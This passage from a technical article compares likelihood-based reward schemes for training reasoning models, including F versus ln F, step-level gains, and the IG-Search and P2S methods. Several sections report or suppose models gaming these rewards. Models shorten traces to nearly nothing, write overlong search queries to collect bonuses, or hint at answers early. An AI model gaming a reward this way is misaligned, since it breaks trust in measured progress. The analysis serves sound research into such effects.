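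| Trace | F after the trace | Advantage if the reward is F | Advantage if the reward is ln F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies correctly | 0.97 | +0.55 | +1.66 |
| Right method, but stops before the calculation | 0.60 | +0.18 | +1.18 |
| Misreads 24% as 20% | 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.61 |
| Adds the percentages | 0.02 | −0.40 | −2.22 |

The two bad traces get similar advantages if the reward is F, but very different ones if it is ln F. With either reward, every token in a trace gets the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing.

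The model can also raise this reward without writing better traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the direction in which training changes the model's parameters, averaged over traces, as

ln F × ∇ ln P(trace) + ∇ ln F

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction that increases a quantity fastest. The first term makes high-scoring traces more likely. The second makes the reference answer more likely after whatever trace the model wrote, which amounts to ordinary training on the answer. Piao and Park leave out the second term.

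### Probability or log-probability

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several of these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. They used mathematics problems with short answers from MATH and DeepScaleR, and tasks with long answers from NuminaMath (proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions). Their baselines were reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and *supervised fine-tuning*, which here trains the model to give the reference answer without any reasoning.

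The table gives the main results for short answers, with 32 traces per question. "Top-choice accuracy" is the model's accuracy when it always picks its most likely next token. "Sampled accuracy" is its accuracy when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Model and problems | Reward | Top-choice accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
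| Llama, MATH | Correctness | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| | F | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| | ln F | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | Correctness | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.3 |
| | F | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.9 |
| | ln F | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Correctness | 28.6% | 28.5% | 16.9 |
| | F | 31.8% | 28.5% | 10.3 |
| | ln F | 32.4% | 18.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Correctness | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
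| | F | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.3 |
| | ln F | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |

All three rewards greatly improved top-choice accuracy, which was between 10% and 21% before training. The differences between the rewards are mostly small, and each result averages only two runs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beat the correctness reward in this setting, but ln F was slightly behind it for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With only four traces per question, ln F was behind in three of the four comparisons. The likelihood rewards therefore seem about as good as the correctness reward, but not clearly better.

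The choice of reward had a much larger effect on the model's confidence. Because ln F falls steeply as F approaches zero, using it as the reward trains the model to give some probability to every plausible answer. This greatly improves perplexity, but sampled answers are wrong more often.

On long answers, F barely worked as a reward, because the probability of matching a whole proof word for word is close to zero. Llama's perplexity on proofs was 3.62 both before and after training with F. Training with ln F lowered it to 3.04, the same as supervised fine-tuning.

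The match occurred because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Its traces on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. On short-answer problems, traces also shortened early in training with ln F, but then lengthened again to final averages of about 300 to 530 tokens.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause of the initial drop. Before training, longer traces for the same question tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability, so using ln F as the reward favored short ones. Penalties for short traces, or for moving too far from the original model, kept the traces longer but made the answers less probable. The researchers also tried first training the model to predict answers that follow a trace. This kept traces at around 100 to 200 tokens, but the results still only matched supervised fine-tuning. They note that an earlier study beat supervised fine-tuning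 on long answers with a related reward, after about ten times as much training.

### A reward for each step

The simplest step-level reward is the step gain. In the four-step trace used earlier to compare scales, the calculation would get +2.71 and the method that didn't apply would get −0.22. A whole-trace reward would give both steps the same credit.

*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* uses this kind of reward for models that search for information over several turns. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. instead measure the correct answer's likelihood under a separate teacher model. They report that this improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model's average exact-match score by 11.8% over standard reinforcement learning. Their formula is a form of *potential-based shaping*, designed to help the model learn without changing which behavior is best overall.

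Rewards based on the change in score between steps can miss useful work. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses the change in average accuracy from one step to the next, which it reports is zero for most steps because progress often takes several steps. It therefore gives earlier steps a discounted share of a later reward. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) addresses a similar problem with pairs of facts that help only in combination, where the model gets no reward until it collects the second fact. The paper adds a reward at the end for each fact the model kept, based on how much the score would fall without that fact.

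Piao and Park assign credit to individual tokens. They give the model the reference answer along with the question, then compare each reasoning token's probability with its probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens whose probability rises more get more of the trace's credit. Compared with a whole-trace likelihood reward, this method raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, and from 36.4% to 37.0% on four general ones. More than half of the mathematics and science improvement came from AMC23, where the model solved four more of the 40 competition problems.

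### Paying only for a new best score

*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it raises the correct answer's log-probability, averaged over its tokens, above its highest earlier value:

reward(i) = max(0, score(i) − best score before step i)

The table shows how this works in an invented trace with a one-token answer.

| Step | F afterwards | Step gain | Reward |
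|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.05 | | |
| 1. Suggests the right answer | 0.30 | +1.79 | 1.79 |
| 2. Doubts it | 0.05 | −1.79 | 0 |
| 3. Returns to it | 0.30 | +1.79 | 0 |
| 4. Confirms it by calculation | 0.90 | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Total | | +2.89 | 2.89 |

If the method rewarded every rise and ignored every fall, the trace's reward would be 4.68, and the model could increase its reward by repeatedly expressing doubt about its answer and then returning to it. Comparing each score with the previous best prevents this. Ordinary step gains also prevent it, because the falls cancel the rises.

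"Step-wise marginal information gain" adds up the rewards for each step and applies the total to all the reasoning tokens, so despite the name, every step in a trace gets the same credit in training. The total is always the best score minus the starting score, and the starting score is the same for every trace of a question. In effect, the method rewards a trace for the best score it reaches at any point, even if the model later abandons the correct answer. A separate reward for a correct final answer counteracts this.

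The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared their method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which here rewarded correct answers. On SCQ5K-EN, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 64% before training, 62% with GRPO and 73% with their method. But their method also includes supervised training on the model's own correct traces, so this comparison can't show how much the step scores helped. On AIME 2025, the full method solved 13.3% of the problems (four out of 30), but it solved none without the supervised training.

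### Scoring progress along a reference solution

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, use the reference answer's probability directly only at the last step. At earlier steps, they measure whether the trace makes the rest of a good solution more probable:

1. They give the model the question and the correct answer, and have it write several solutions.
2. They keep the solution after which the correct answer is most probable.
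3. They divide each new trace, written without the answer, into equal steps.
4. After each step, they measure how much the trace so far raises the log-probability of a remaining part of the reference solution, compared with a masked version of the trace. They use whichever remaining part gives the largest increase.
5. They average the step scores, giving later steps more weight.

The average serves as a reward only when every trace for a question fails. Otherwise, the reward depends on the final answers alone.

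In one example, two traces both end in a wrong answer, so a correctness reward would be the same for both. But the trace that starts with the wrong dates scores 0.12 at that step, while the one that correctly identifies what the question is about scores 0.87.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, *P2S* reached 70.7% on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting, compared with 68.4% without the step scores. Accuracy fell to 66.2% when the researchers chose reference solutions at random and to 68.0% when they weighted all steps equally. Both results are below the 68.4% reached without step scores, so the benefit depends heavily on how the reference solutions are chosen and the steps are weighted. On medical questions, the method reached 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for the best alternative and 21.8% before training.

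### Comparing real documents with random ones

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, train a model to search Wikipedia while it reasons. After each search, the model summarises what it found. The researchers score the search by comparing the correct answer's log-probability in two conditions:

score = ln F_norm with the real documents − average ln F_norm with random documents

The random documents and their summaries come from searches for other questions, and the average is over three such replacements. Only the tokens of the search query receive the reward, because the query determines which documents the search returns.

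In one question, the model must name the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. A search found a page about Wilhelm Wundt that gives his father's name, Maximilian. The answer's log-probability was −1.82 with that page and −3.54 with random pages, so the search scored the difference, +1.72.

The score can also penalise a good search. In one example, the model could already answer correctly that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. The page it found also mentioned 1887, which made 1889 slightly less probable than it was with random documents, so the search scored −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and reduce the remaining negative scores to a tenth of their size.

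They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven sets of questions. The table shows what happened when they changed parts of the method.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0% |
| No step reward | 40.3% |
| Comparison with no documents instead of random ones | 40.3% |
| Negative scores at full strength | 39.1% |
| Reward not divided by the length of the query | 40.8% |

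Using an input without documents as the baseline is close to measuring an ordinary before-and-after step gain, and it gave no benefit. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the two inputs differing in length, which same-length filler controls for. Using the negative scores at full strength taught the model to avoid searching.

The step reward is most useful when every trace for a question fails, because a correctness reward then gives them all the same score. Every trace failed on 58% of questions at the start of training and 10% at the end.

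### What training does to the curve

A model trained on the score may learn to raise it in ways that make its answer curve less informative. *IG-Search* provides the clearest example. When the researchers didn't divide the reward by the query's length, every token of a query received the full bonus, so the model wrote abnormally long queries and its searches got worse.

A greater concern for answer curves is that a model might learn to state or hint at its answer early. The incentive depends on how the reward is calculated. Suppose one trace reaches F = 0.97 at its first step by guessing correctly, and another reaches it at the last step by calculation. A whole-trace reward and the sum of the step gains are each the same for both traces. A reward that averages F over all steps would favor the guess. Rewarding the best score reached doesn't favor an early guess, but it could encourage a model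 to name one candidate after another until one raises the score.

Two of the methods could also encourage hints because they use the correct answer during training. Piao and Park give more credit to tokens that become more probable when the model has the answer, and these probably include tokens that state the answer. Zhong and colleagues take their reference solutions from a model that already had the answer, and select the solution that makes the answer most probable.

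None of the experiments described here tests whether likelihood rewards make models state their answers earlier, though the concern is plausible. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that ordinary correctness rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, but does not test this.

The choice of reward changes the readings. After training on DeepScaleR, Qwen had almost the same top-choice accuracy with the correctness reward (38.3%) as with ln F (37.9%). But the correct answer's average log-probability per token was lower with the correctness reward (−3.55) than with ln F (−0.59). On the probability scale, the correctness reward gave the higher result. Sampled accuracy, which is the average of F after the complete trace, was 0.39 with the correctness reward and 0.26 with ln F. A comparison of the two models' curves could therefore favor either model, depending on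 the scale.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also affects the measured probabilities. The correctness reward raised Qwen's top-choice accuracy on DeepScaleR from 14.0% to 38.3%, while the correct answer's average log-probability fell from −2.57 to −3.55.

A rising score during training is also hard to interpret. In *IG-Search*, the average search score rose from about 0.15 to 0.61. Some of this was probably real improvement, because the searches found documents containing the answer more often than searches by models trained without the step reward. But the score is measured after the model writes a summary, and a separate reward encouraged it to include the correct answer there. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model writing the answer in its summaries more often.

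Liang and colleagues argue that the model wasn't gaming the score, because first searches continued to score higher than later ones. They say inflating all the scores uniformly would have made them converge. But adding the same amount to every score would leave the gaps unchanged, so this evidence is weak.

To find out how training changed a curve, a researcher can save the model from before training and have each version score both sets of traces:

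| | Traces from before training | Traces from after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored by the original model** | The original curve | Shows the effect of the new text |
| **Scored by the trained model** | Shows the effect of the new scoring | The new curve |

If the original model's curve rises earlier on the new traces, the text itself has changed. The next step is to check where each trace first states the correct answer. If that point has also moved earlier, masking the answer and rescoring the traces can show whether the early rise came from the stated answer or from the reasoning around it.
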